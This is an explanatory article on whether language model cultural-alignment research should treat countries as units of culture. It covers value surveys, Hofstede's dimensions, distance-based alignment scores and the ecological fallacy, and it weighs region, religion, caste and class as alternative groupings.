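# Treating countries as cultures in language model alignment research

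## How countries came to stand for cultures in language model research

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known example. People around the world use these programs for letters, homework and advice, and since about 2020 researchers have tried to measure how well the answers fit users' cultures. To do this, researchers must first decide which people share a culture, and studies of values usually group people by country. For example, a researcher tells the model to answer as a person from Jordan, gives it an opinion questionnaire, and compares its answers with the average answers of Jordanians.

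Researchers disagree about whether it is sound to treat countries as cultures. Some defend the country as the best unit available. Others would replace it with regions, ethnic groups, religions, classes or generations. Still others object to assigning cultures to groups of people at all.

The group that a study treats as sharing one culture is its *unit of culture*. A *proxy* is something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe. Nobody can observe a whole culture directly, so every study of this kind uses proxies. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *demographic proxies*, which are attributes of people such as country, language, religion, age or class, from *semantic proxies*, which are subject matters such as food, kinship, etiquette or values. A study can combine the two, for instance by studying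 the festivals of one country. A *country proxy* is the use of a person's country to stand for that person's culture. *Cultural alignment* is how closely a model's answers match those of a given group of people, so researchers must choose a group before they can measure it.

### Where the country figures come from

Many of the figures come from value surveys, which are questionnaires about attitudes, given to samples of people in many countries. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, has covered almost 120 societies. In each, its interviewers ask a representative national sample a standard set of questions about religion, family, work, politics, national identity, tolerance and well-being. A sister project, the European Values Study, shares part of the questionnaire. The two projects' joint file for 2017 to 2022 covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions, according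 to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice.

For 2017 to 2022, the World Values Survey set sample sizes by country, with an effective sample (the sample size after allowing for how the interviewers chose people) of 1,200 in countries with more than two million inhabitants and 1,000 in smaller ones. A sample of 1,200 is large enough for national estimates, since the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is at most about 3 percentage points. But a minority that makes up 5% of the population would contribute about 60 of those respondents, and the margin for them alone would be about 13 points.

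The other familiar set of country figures comes from a survey of company staff by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. He joined IBM in 1965 as a manager of personnel research and ran an employee opinion survey in more than 70 national subsidiaries, with over 100,000 questionnaires, according to Geert Hofstede's online exhibition. *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research Cultural Dimensions*, by Boyd, lists the four dimensions from the early work: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede took a fifth, long-term orientation, from a later questionnaire developed with Chinese employees and managers. The current version has six dimensions, each scored from roughly 0 to 100. *The 6D model of national culture*, on Geert Hofstede's website, explains that each dimension came from comparing countries with one another. The scores therefore describe countries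 and were never meant to place an individual on the scale.

Language model researchers have used both Hofstede's framework and the World Values Survey. In *How Culturally Aligned are Large Language Models?*, Masoud (2024) proposed Hofstede's framework as a test of cultural alignment. *Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios* uses the same framework's dimensions as its model of national values. The clearest example of the method, however, uses the World Values Survey.

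### The standard study, step by step

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Newer models have long since surpassed all five, but later researchers still copy the paper's procedure.

Tao and colleagues began by merging the World Values Survey with the European Values Study for 2005 to 2022, which gave them 393,536 individual responses from 112 countries and territories. They kept ten items from the questionnaire: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, the most important aims for the country, and the qualities children should learn at home. They dropped five countries that lacked valid answers to at least one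 item, leaving 107.

The ten items are the basis of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. To draw it, the researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the combinations of answers along which respondents differ most. Two combinations become the axes. One runs from survival values to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular values. As the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains them, the secular end means a much reduced role for organized religion, and the self-expression end means that individuals plan their lives with more independence from obligations to kin. Every respondent receives a score on each component, PC1 and PC2, which Tao and colleagues rescaled to fit the published map:

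x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

They then averaged x and y over all respondents in a country for each survey year, and averaged those yearly results to get a single point for each country.

The two axes account for 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so the map omits most of the differences between respondents. Averaging the answers by country then removes the differences along those two axes between people from the same country.

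Tao and colleagues then gave the model the same ten questions with the instruction "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and told it to reply with only a number or an option, without reasons. They repeated this with ten wordings of the instruction ("typical person", "world citizen" and so on), set the model to give its most likely answer each time, and used the same formulas to place the average on the map. They then asked the questions again for every country, with an instruction that began, for Thailand, "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Telling a model to answer as a member of a named culture, here a country, is called *cultural prompting*.

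The score is the straight-line distance between the model's dot and the country's dot:

d = √[(x<sub>model</sub> − x<sub>country</sub>)² + (y<sub>model</sub> − y<sub>country</sub>)²]

A smaller d counts as better cultural alignment.

When the instruction named no country, all five models landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was closest to the survey averages for Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and farthest from those for Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of countries and territories. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94.

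The pattern holds outside OpenAI's commercial products. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on five models that anyone can download, using the shorter instruction "You are a citizen of" followed by the country. These models also clustered in one Western-leaning part of the map, and naming the country again reduced the average distance.

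| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | Tao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | Eren and colleagues |
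| Llama 4 (16×17B) | 2.82 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | Eren and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | Eren and colleagues |

Eren and colleagues also used software to search for the instruction that minimized the distance to the country dots, and tested the result on countries left out of the search. For Llama 4, the average distance fell to 0.82. They caution that the distance is a proxy, and that a model could score well on it and still behave inappropriately in a long conversation or a policy analysis. Tao and colleagues had used the country average to describe models, but this experiment uses it as a target for tuning them.

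These results are good evidence that the models' default answers are much closer to some national averages than to others. They don't show how many people in a country a model resembles. A model at a distance of 0.36 from Jordan's average could resemble most Jordanians or hardly any.

### What a country average leaves out

An invented country makes the difficulty plain. Suppose it has two halves of equal size, north and south, and a survey asks whether grown children should take their parents into their own homes. In the north 90% of people say yes, in the south 30%. The national figure is

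0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

A researcher now asks a model the question many times, each time asking it to answer as a citizen of this country, and it says yes in 60% of its replies. This matches the national figure, so the measured error is zero, even though 60% is 30 points too low for the northern half of the country and 30 points too high for the southern half.

The scoring also doesn't reward a model that gets one half of the country right. A model that said yes 90% of the time would match the north exactly, but the country measure would give it a 30-point error. A different country, in which 60% of people say yes in every town and village, would produce the same target, so a model that said yes 60% of the time would get a perfect score for both countries.

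The loss matters to anyone using the model to guess what a particular person thinks. Someone who knows only the national figure does best by always guessing yes, which is right for 60% of people. If they also know which half of the country each person lives in, they can guess yes for northerners and no for southerners and be right for 80% of people (90% of northerners and 70% of southerners).

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) move towards comparing the full spread of opinion instead of a single typical answer. They define cultural alignment as reproducing the distribution of values in a population, arguing that every culture contains a variety of stances and is characterised by their mix. They ask the model to imagine a survey of several random people and write down the replies, rather than treating it as one respondent. For each topic, they calculate the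 share in favour among the imagined people and in the real survey, then check how well the two sets of shares correlate across topics.

A distribution of answers shows disagreement within a country, which the single dot on the map does not. But it would still not reveal the split between north and south in the invented country. The distribution of answers to a yes-or-no question is one number, 60% yes, and a model can reproduce it without reflecting any difference between the regions. To recover the split, a researcher has to know who gave which answer. The survey files contain some of that information, since the samples have to be representative by gender, age, education and religion, but researchers lose it when they average the answers.

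Only data can show how closely real countries resemble the invented one, and the example establishes that a score computed against a country average cannot show this.

### How common the practice is

Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in large language models, published between 2020 and 2024, and found that none explicitly defined culture. They therefore had to infer what each paper meant by culture from the data it used. The papers nearly always identified groups of people by place or language: 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. "Region" often means a country, though some researchers grouped countries into blocs such as the Middle East, and Wibowo and colleagues (2023) studied only Jakarta because they doubted that one could define a general culture even within Indonesia.

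Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) read and labelled 378 papers for *CULTUREMINE*, a much larger count with different results. Language was the main proxy for culture in 72.8% of the papers, a country or other geographic region in 22.2%, and something else in 5%, or about 19 papers.

The difference between the two reviews' counts is weak evidence that researchers are giving up on geography, because the reviews counted different things. Adilazuarda and colleagues covered only text-based work on large language models. Chakraborty and colleagues covered all of natural language processing, including machine translation, slang, hate speech and image description, and translation researchers have little choice but to sort material by language. They also kept only papers that contributed a new dataset or method, and excluded those that only ran existing models on existing datasets. That rule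 would probably exclude a simple study that puts an old questionnaire to a new model, although Tao and colleagues' paper was included. Finally, they assigned each paper one main proxy, while the earlier review had a separate category for papers that used both. Neither team measured how much each of these choices affected the counts.

Few papers in the larger collection work with value surveys. Chakraborty and colleagues describe survey-based cultural alignment, their name for predicting how a given culture answers a value survey, as relatively sparse, and found that few dataset builders draw on such surveys. The dominance of language across the field is therefore little evidence about studies of values. Those studies still use countries, in large part because the surveys sample countries and Hofstede scored countries. A researcher who wants a human benchmark for Jordan can download one, but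 a benchmark for all Arabic speakers would have to be assembled from national samples, and the researcher would have to decide how much weight to give each country.

Tao and colleagues had further reasons for naming a country in the prompt instead of switching the prompt's language. Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Spanish are each spoken in countries with different values. Many people also have to write in English at work but still want their writing to reflect their own values instead of American ones. In earlier tests across 14 countries and languages, switching languages did not bring a model's answers into line with national survey results.

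Some researchers vary both the language of the prompt and the country it names. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses to culturally anchored mental health attitudes*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) showed two models a message from a friend that hinted at mild depression. They wrote the scenario in Chinese or English and, separately, told the model to reply like people who live in China or in the United States. Although the study varies language separately, its "cultural" factor is still the name of a country.

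Studies that use language as their only cue still tend to use countries as the benchmark. Rystrøm and colleagues never name a nationality in their prompts, because real users seldom state theirs. They treat a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane and compare the replies with survey answers from Denmark. Danish and Dutch suited this method because each is spoken mainly in one country. For Portuguese, they had to ask whether the model's replies were closer to answers from Portugal or Brazil, since people in the two countries answer the survey differently.

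## The case for the country as the unit

Few defenders of the country proxy think it is perfect. Geert Hofstede, who produced the country scores described above, accepted a standard objection to his work, that nations are not the best units for studying cultures. In *Dimensions do not exist*, a reply to his critic Brendan McSweeney, Hofstede (2002) answered that nations were usually the only units available for comparison and "better than nothing".

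Much of the case for using countries is practical. Smith and Bond (2019), in *Cultures and Persons*, write that psychologists have concentrated on nations for purely pragmatic reasons. Researchers can easily average survey answers by nation and check the averages against national statistics on wealth or inequality. Hofstede relied heavily on such checks, and by 2001 he could list more than 400 significant correlations between his country scores and data from other sources. Few ethnic groups or religions have comparable statistics.

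The argument from availability is weaker for some data than for others. *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006* (Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth, 2017) points out that Hofstede's framework comes only as country scores, but that anyone can download the individual answers behind the World Values Survey. Researchers can use those answers to group respondents by region or religion instead, although some groups will be small.

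Defenders also argue that countries shape the people who live in them. National governments write the laws on marriage and inheritance and often decide what schools teach, and many people follow national news. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede claims that people acquire their basic values before the age of ten, from family, neighbourhood and early schooling, and that they do so inside a nation. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted people who had rated the safety of AI output into cultural zones, using either their country of birth or their country of residence. Zones based on country of birth explained the ratings better, which fits Hofstede's claim. But both groupings relied on countries, so the comparison can't show that a birth country matters more than a religion or a region.

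In the early 1970s, Hofstede gave some of the questions from his IBM survey to 362 managers from other organizations, who came from about 30 countries and were attending a business school in Switzerland. They all answered in English, and the main country differences appeared again, so neither IBM nor the translations could have produced them.

### What country comparisons have found

Comparing models with countries has also exposed faults that researchers could easily have missed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Its human data came from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate it is to do 15 everyday things (such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper) in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked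 four models to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give each of these 150 scenarios, and repeated every question five times per model.

They scored the answers in two ways. First, they divided the spread of a model's 90 estimates for a scenario by the spread of the 90 survey averages to see whether the model got the size of the differences right. A result of 1 would mean equally large differences. Second, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of figures to see whether the model correctly identified the stricter societies. Here 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

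| Model | Spread between societies, relative to the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models made societies look about half as different as they are, and for many scenarios their ratings only weakly matched which societies disapproved more. The match was best for kissing and flirting and poor for ordinary acts such as talking. Within a single society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than the survey respondents' did, so a general avoidance of extreme ratings doesn't explain the small differences between societies.

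In the study, Algerians and Saudis gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced that difference, whether the researchers asked in English or in Arabic. A study that treated Arabic speakers as a single culture could not have detected this failure.

The human benchmark did not use representative samples, and on average 70% of respondents were students. Eriksson and colleagues checked their results against representative surveys where they could. On belief in God, for example, their national averages correlated at 0.85 with those from such surveys, and averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all respondents. Even so, the practical defence is limited, because the representative national samples that make countries convenient exist only for some subjects. Researchers who want to study everyday manners have to use less representative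 samples.

The second country-level study, by Eren and colleagues, tested five Western-leaning downloadable models. The benefit of a software-tuned instruction varied greatly by country. GPT-OSS (120B), the largest of the five, moved 4.29 units closer to the survey average for Jordan but only 0.14 closer to that for the United States, where it started much closer. For Llama 3.3, none of the tuned instructions beat the plain sentence naming the country.

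In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) studied the advice models give instead of their questionnaire answers. He wrote ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage, ageing parents and a manager's bad decision, and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He varied the language and, separately, whether the message included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models rated each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

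Replies to the English messages averaged 4.23 when no country appeared and 3.71 when one did. In standard deviations, the drop was 1.21 for Gemini, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude, although Claude's margin of error includes zero. The comparison is rough because the 4.23 comes from a single set of replies scored as if the user were American, while the 3.71 covers nine other countries. The rating models were also given each user's supposed country, which could have influenced their scores.

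Nigeria allows a cleaner check because every Nigerian message was in English. The replies averaged 4.17 without the country sentence and 3.77 with it. The raters believed the user was Nigerian in both cases, so the drop of 0.4 points must come from the replies. This is good evidence that naming a country changes the advice, at least for Nigeria.

It is harder to tell whether the advice shifted to match each country's values. Jeripity Venkata reports that replies were on average 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, while replies for Japan were less individualist than the survey answers. The survey figures behind this comparison look unreliable. India's score on women's careers is 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the appendix. China scores exactly 1 on authority and Mexico exactly 5, which, on the scale as the paper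 describes it, would require everyone surveyed in each country to have given the same extreme answer.

Two further studies suggest why a country's name is useful to a model. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three models did better on five English-speaking countries than on 70 others. When the models were given evidence about the relevant values, the gap was 20 to 22 percentage points. Adding the country cut it to between 6 and 7. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes what models know about a country as coarse but useful. This knowledge helped most for countries whose survey answers differ in several ways from those of English-speaking countries, such as India, China and Kenya. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prompts changed the models' answers considerably but often brought them little closer to the survey answers.

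### Culture as a property of groups

The results so far show that country names are useful. In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov (2021) make the bolder claim that nations are the main units of culture. They define culture as a collective phenomenon and argue that critics who point to differences between individuals are therefore talking about something else. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that pulls the people who grow up in it towards a central tendency, with subcultures that have pulls of their own but stay within the nation's orbit.

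Proponents of using the country as the unit rely on what they call the "miracle of aggregation" to find the centre of a country's culture. Each person's answer to a survey question partly reflects temperament, mood or a misreading of the question. If these personal deviations are independent and have variance W, the average of n people's answers has variance W/n around the true average, so with enough people the deviations almost cancel out.

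Averaging also changes how important countries look. The *between-country share* is the part of all variation in answers that is due to differences between country averages, from 0 to 1. Suppose that differences between countries have a variance of 10, differences between towns in the same country 5, and differences between people in the same town 85. For individuals, the between-country share is

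10 / (10 + 5 + 85) = 0.10.

Now replace the individuals with town averages, each based on 50 people. The 85 shrinks to 85/50 = 1.7, and the share becomes

10 / (10 + 5 + 1.7) = 0.60.

Akaliyski and colleagues averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region and found that differences between nations accounted for most of the variation among these averages. When they plotted groups from within five large countries, the groups formed distinct national clusters. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings explained very little beyond what nations already explained.

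In the invented example, though, the people and the towns are the same in both calculations. Countries differ from one another twice as much as towns do, both before and after the averaging. The share rises only because averaging removes the differences between neighbours. The higher figure is relevant to whether a town resembles the rest of its country, but 0.10 is still the one to use for guessing what one resident thinks.

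Averaging answers across a country removes slips and passing moods, but it also removes the sincere convictions of an atheist in a devout town. Whether those convictions count as noise depends on the purpose. Someone studying nations can ignore them, but someone advising the atheist needs to take them into account.

Defining culture as something that belongs to groups doesn't show that the nation is the right group, since a region, a faith or a social class is also a group. The case for nations has to come from the data on clusters and explained variation, which other data could overturn.

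Averaging also cancels only errors that differ from person to person. *Clusters of cultures* describes two errors that people in the same country may share. They may understand a question differently from people elsewhere, or they may use the answer scale differently. If everyone in one country avoids the ends of the scale, surveying more of them won't remove the error. Some of what a country's average appears to show about its culture could therefore come from how people there fill in questionnaires.

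Bond, one of the four, had made the case more cautiously with Smith two years earlier. Smith and Bond reject Hofstede's early description of national culture as a "collective programming of the mind", because people in the same country differ in their values far more than countries do. They prefer the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's view that a country's scores are signs of an underlying structure, which may include its laws, schools, workplaces, languages and family arrangements. Because people can live under the same structure without agreeing about it, this version of the theory is compatible with wide disagreement inside a country, which is harder to reconcile with the gravitational version.

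### The ecological fallacy

Hofstede answered the objection that people within a country differ by saying that his scores had never described individuals. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, he recalls struggling for a long time to analyse the IBM questionnaires person by person, then finding that the answers made much more sense when he compared country averages. He concluded that the dimensions for comparing societies are completely different from those for comparing individuals.

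The *ecological fallacy* is the error of treating a group average, such as a society's score, as a fact about individual members. Hofstede takes the idea from a 1950 paper by Robinson. The error can lead to wrong conclusions, not just imprecise ones, because two traits that rise together across countries may be unrelated, or even opposed, across people.

In an invented example, 10% of adults in country A live with their parents and 20% send their parents money, while in country B 40% live with them and 50% send money. Both habits are more common in country B, so a researcher could reasonably combine them into a score for family duty. But people who live with their parents don't need to send them money, so in this example nobody does both. Among individuals in either country, having one habit therefore rules out the other, the opposite of what the country figures suggest. Hofstede had something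 like this in mind when he wrote that individuals in a society often supplement each other.

The warning is widely accepted but often ignored. Brewer and Venaik (2012) found in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* that researchers and teachers kept applying national scores to individuals, although the dimensions don't exist at the individual level. Beugelsdijk and colleagues, who defend the country as a unit for business research, call the habit a "(mal)practice" and report that it has declined. Hofstede himself wasn't entirely consistent, because in the same essay where he explains the fallacy, he also says that gender and nationality are the most decisive influences on our basic values, which is a claim about individuals.

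### Cultural prompting and the single user

Hofstede's reply answers one criticism of his scores, but it creates a difficulty for using national averages in a chatbot, which normally talks to one person. Developers who tune a chatbot to answer each Jordanian with the Jordanian average are making the inference from country to individual that Hofstede ruled out.

This problem affects the three country-level studies of 2026 to different degrees. Eriksson and colleagues avoid it because they asked the models to estimate a society's average and compared the estimate with that average. Eren and colleagues told the model that it was one citizen and then scored it against the whole country. That is harmless for finding out what the model associates with a country, but it becomes an error if someone uses the tuned instruction to decide what a particular citizen wants to hear.

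Jeripity Venkata's audit is the most open to criticism. In one of his dilemmas, a recently married woman says that her husband and both families expect her to leave her job, but that she doesn't want to give up her career. She asks what to do. If she is from India and the model encourages her to keep working, the audit scores the reply as too individualist, because the average Indian respondent takes a more traditional view of women's work. But she has told the model her own view, which is much better evidence of her values than a national average. Jeripity Venkata says that he measured how models behave and not what users want, and within that limit his finding that country labels change advice is still valid. It doesn't show that advice closer to the national average would have served her better.

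A defender can reply that an average is still the best available guess about a stranger. If answers within a country have variance V around an average μ, and a model guesses g for a randomly chosen resident, the expected squared error is

V + (g − μ)².

The expected error is smallest when g equals μ, so a model given only the user's country should guess the national average. In the earlier invented example, V is 90 (5 between towns and 85 between neighbours). If the model's usual answer is 6 points away from the country's average, its expected error is 90 + 6² = 126. Switching to the country's average cuts that by 29%, to 90. The gain is largest for the countries farthest from the model's default, as Eren and colleagues found for Jordan. But most of the error remains, and only information about the person can reduce it.

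This reply supports using the country as a starting point that a model drops as soon as the user reveals something more specific, but it doesn't show whether models do drop it. *The Culture Within* found that a model gives an incomplete answer when it has no norm to go on, and a confidently wrong one when it is given a norm that contradicts the right one. Beugelsdijk and colleagues suggest that researchers use a country's average together with its variance, which indicates how far they can trust the average. The same safeguard would apply to models. The country is a good starting point where its people mostly agree, but where they are divided, a model should treat it as tentative or ask the user.

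Smith and Bond offer the defender a better answer that avoids the fallacy altogether. They treat culture as the context in which a person acts and borrow a formula from the psychologist Kurt Lewin, in which behaviour depends on both personality and situation. On this view, the national average describes the people around the user, not the user. A model could tell the married woman what relatives and employers in her country are likely to expect, and how they might react if she refuses, while relying on what she has said for her own values. National figures suit this purpose, particularly where the law is part of the situation.

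They are less suited to it where the people around her differ from the country as a whole. The people who expect her to stop working are her husband, in-laws and neighbours, who belong to a particular town, faith and class. Smith and Bond themselves describe a person's birth culture as a distant influence that reaches them through closer groups, such as family, school and workplace.

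## The case for other groups: region, ethnicity, religion, class and generation

Researchers who find the country too broad could use another group as their unit of culture, such as a region, a faith or a class. Several reviews have tried to classify the possible groups.

### How reviewers sort culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues labelled the data in each paper they had collected, then sorted the resulting 12 labels into demographic and semantic proxies. Besides the attributes already mentioned, the demographic proxies include ethnicity, race and gender. Attributes can also combine, as in the Indian middle class.

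The semantic family uses a borrowed list of 21 subject areas in which culture strongly influences how people use words. The list includes food and drink, kinship, the body, the house, time, quantity, animals, and emotions and values. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 dealt only with emotions and values, and none studied kinship, time or quantity.

Every study has to choose both a group of people and a subject, so it combines the two kinds of proxy, as a study of one country's festivals does. A group that suits one subject may be wrong for another. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) point out in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* that tofu pudding in China is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north, so a study of food there would do better to group people by region than by country.

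Medical advice follows national borders more closely. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares osteoporosis guidelines. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk tool that uses about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries share a tool that uses bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables.

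An earlier paper, *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), lists four dimensions on which cultures differ but leaves open who belongs to each culture. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) *Linguistic form and style* is how people express things. In Polish, for example, a polite offer of help can take the form of a command, which English speakers would find rude. *Common ground* is the knowledge that people in a culture assume everyone shares. *Aboutness* is what they care to talk about. Beer reviews, for example, are a standard test material for language software but have little relevance where nobody drinks beer. *Objectives and values* are the goals people strive for.

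Liu and colleagues tried to bring the people and the subject matter into one scheme. It has three branches and eleven elements:

- The ideational branch covers concepts, knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems.
- The linguistic branch covers dialects, and styles, registers and genres.
- The social branch covers relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics.

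Nationality is one item under demographics, alongside income, education, location, political views and family status. A researcher who replaces countries with ethnic groups therefore changes one element out of eleven. The relationship between two speakers, which determines how politely a Korean or Japanese speaker should address someone, would still be missing. Liu and colleagues surveyed 127 publications and concluded that most work follows standard languages or national borders and neglects the linguistic and social elements.

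The scheme of Adilazuarda and colleagues is the most useful of the three for choosing a unit, because it requires researchers to state which people they sampled and on what subject. The other two better show what a values questionnaire leaves out. None of the three gives a rule for choosing between, say, a region and a religion, and in practice researchers often choose whichever is convenient. Chakraborty and colleagues found that dataset builders rely more on coarse proxies than on social science frameworks, which are harder to apply at scale.

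### What each group would add

| Unit of culture | Example | What it captures that a country misses | What it misses itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Northern and southern China | Local food, dialect and custom | Migrants from elsewhere; rich and poor in the same town |
| Ethnic group | Malay Singaporeans | Customs and a language that a minority keeps up inside a country | People of mixed descent; differences of faith, class and age among members |
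| Religion | Buddhists in Singapore | Worship, and rules about food, marriage and mourning | How observant people are; local versions of the same faith |
| Language | Spanish speakers | Shared expressions and media across borders | The gap between Madrid, rural Oaxaca and Buenos Aires |
| Class | The Indian middle class | What money and schooling put within reach | Regional and religious differences between people with equal incomes |
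| Caste | Castes in an Indian district | Marriage partners, rituals, inherited standing | Rich and poor members of one caste; of little use in most other countries |
| Generation | Gen Z | Attitudes formed by events in youth | What young people take over from their families |
| Crossed groups | Rural Buddhists over 60 in one region | Practices found only where memberships overlap | Reliable figures, because surveys reach so few members |

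Caste is a system of hereditary groups of unequal standing, found mainly in South Asia. Adilazuarda and colleagues say that Western debates about diversity and inclusion influence which demographic proxies researchers choose, and that researchers therefore tend to miss attributes such as caste that matter more elsewhere. They did find an exception, a study in which models playing characters of different castes produced biased conversations.

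*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) also describes caste as almost entirely neglected. The researchers asked models for stories about births, weddings and deaths in India, then for "another" or "a different" story, to see whether the mix of castes and religions matched the population. They chose these rituals because they still strongly reflect caste and religion, while many other events reveal little about either. A model could pass a country-level test by describing only one kind of "Indian wedding" that many Indian families would not recognise as theirs.

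Even the attributes that Western researchers do study, such as race, gender and religion, rarely serve as units of culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that most studies of these groups test whether a model insults or stereotypes them, and cover little of what their members believe or do.

### Belonging to several groups at once

The main argument for the alternatives is that people learn from several groups at the same time. A Tamil-speaking Muslim nurse in Singapore may have learned to cook from her mother, to fast at her mosque and to talk to patients at her hospital. Adilazuarda and colleagues write that everyone belongs to several cultures, including political, professional, religious, regional and class-based ones. Which of these matters depends on the situation, and usually on whom a person is contrasting themselves with.

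Governments draw borders to administer territory or to end wars, and these borders need not follow any of the groups from which people learn their habits. Alsace passed between France and Germany four times between 1871 and 1945. A family that stayed in the same village throughout had no reason to change its recipes or feast days each time the border moved.

The argument from overlapping groups shows only that borders may not match cultures. It can't rule out the defenders' reply that states shape the people inside their borders. Data are needed to determine how often borders and cultures fail to match. The comparison by Akaliyski and colleagues favoured nations over ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings as units of culture.

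*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) also supports grouping people by country. It measured how much the distribution of survey answers shifts with each attribute, using a score that is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The average was 0.478 for country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. This is fair evidence against replacing country with any one of the other four attributes, but not against replacing it with region, ethnicity or religion, which are more serious alternatives.

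Singapore, where the state officially recognises several races and religions, provides some contrary evidence. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the country's 2,012 World Values Survey respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs, and recorded each subgroup's most common answer to 214 questions. All the subgroups had the same most common answer to only 49 questions. They agreed most on trust and membership of organisations and least on religion, where they did not all agree on any of the 12 questions.

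People aged 25 to 34 most often said they never attend religious services, while women aged 55 and over most often said they attend once a week. Men of every age were mostly not much worried about a war involving Singapore, but women aged 35 and over were mostly very worried.

However, a small difference in responses can change a group's most common answer. If 51% of one group and 49% of another say yes to a yes-or-no question, their most common answers differ even though the groups are almost identical. Tan and colleagues checked whether chance was producing the differences and found no relation between a subgroup's size and the margin by which its most common answer led. This only partly rules out chance, because the same margin is much less reliable among 30 people than among 1,000. They also compared the full spread of answers, and religion was again the most divisive subject.

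### What smaller groups cost

The main objection to smaller groups is the cost of surveying them. Suppose a country has 5 regions, 4 religions, 3 generations and a division between town and countryside. A study that wants to respect every combination needs

5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120

separate groups, or *cells*. A survey of 1,200 people, the World Values Survey's target for all but the smallest countries, leaves 10 people per cell if they spread evenly. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the usual 95% margin of error for n people is

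1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

The 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points with 1,200 people and about 31 points with 10. If half of a group would say yes, a sample of 10 could easily show 20% or 80%.

| Division | Groups | People per group | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1 | 1,200 | 2.8 |
| Generation | 3 | 400 | 4.9 |
| Religion | 4 | 300 | 5.7 |
| Region | 5 | 240 | 6.3 |
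| Region and religion | 20 | 60 | 12.7 |
| Region, religion and generation | 60 | 20 | 21.9 |
| All four attributes | 120 | 10 | 31.0 |

Real groups differ in size, so some combinations of them contain very few people. If 5% of a population belongs to a religion, 10% lives in a region, 30% belongs to a generation and 40% lives in the countryside, and these traits are independent, then 0.06% of the population has all four. A survey of 1,200 people would include an average of 0.7 people from that group.

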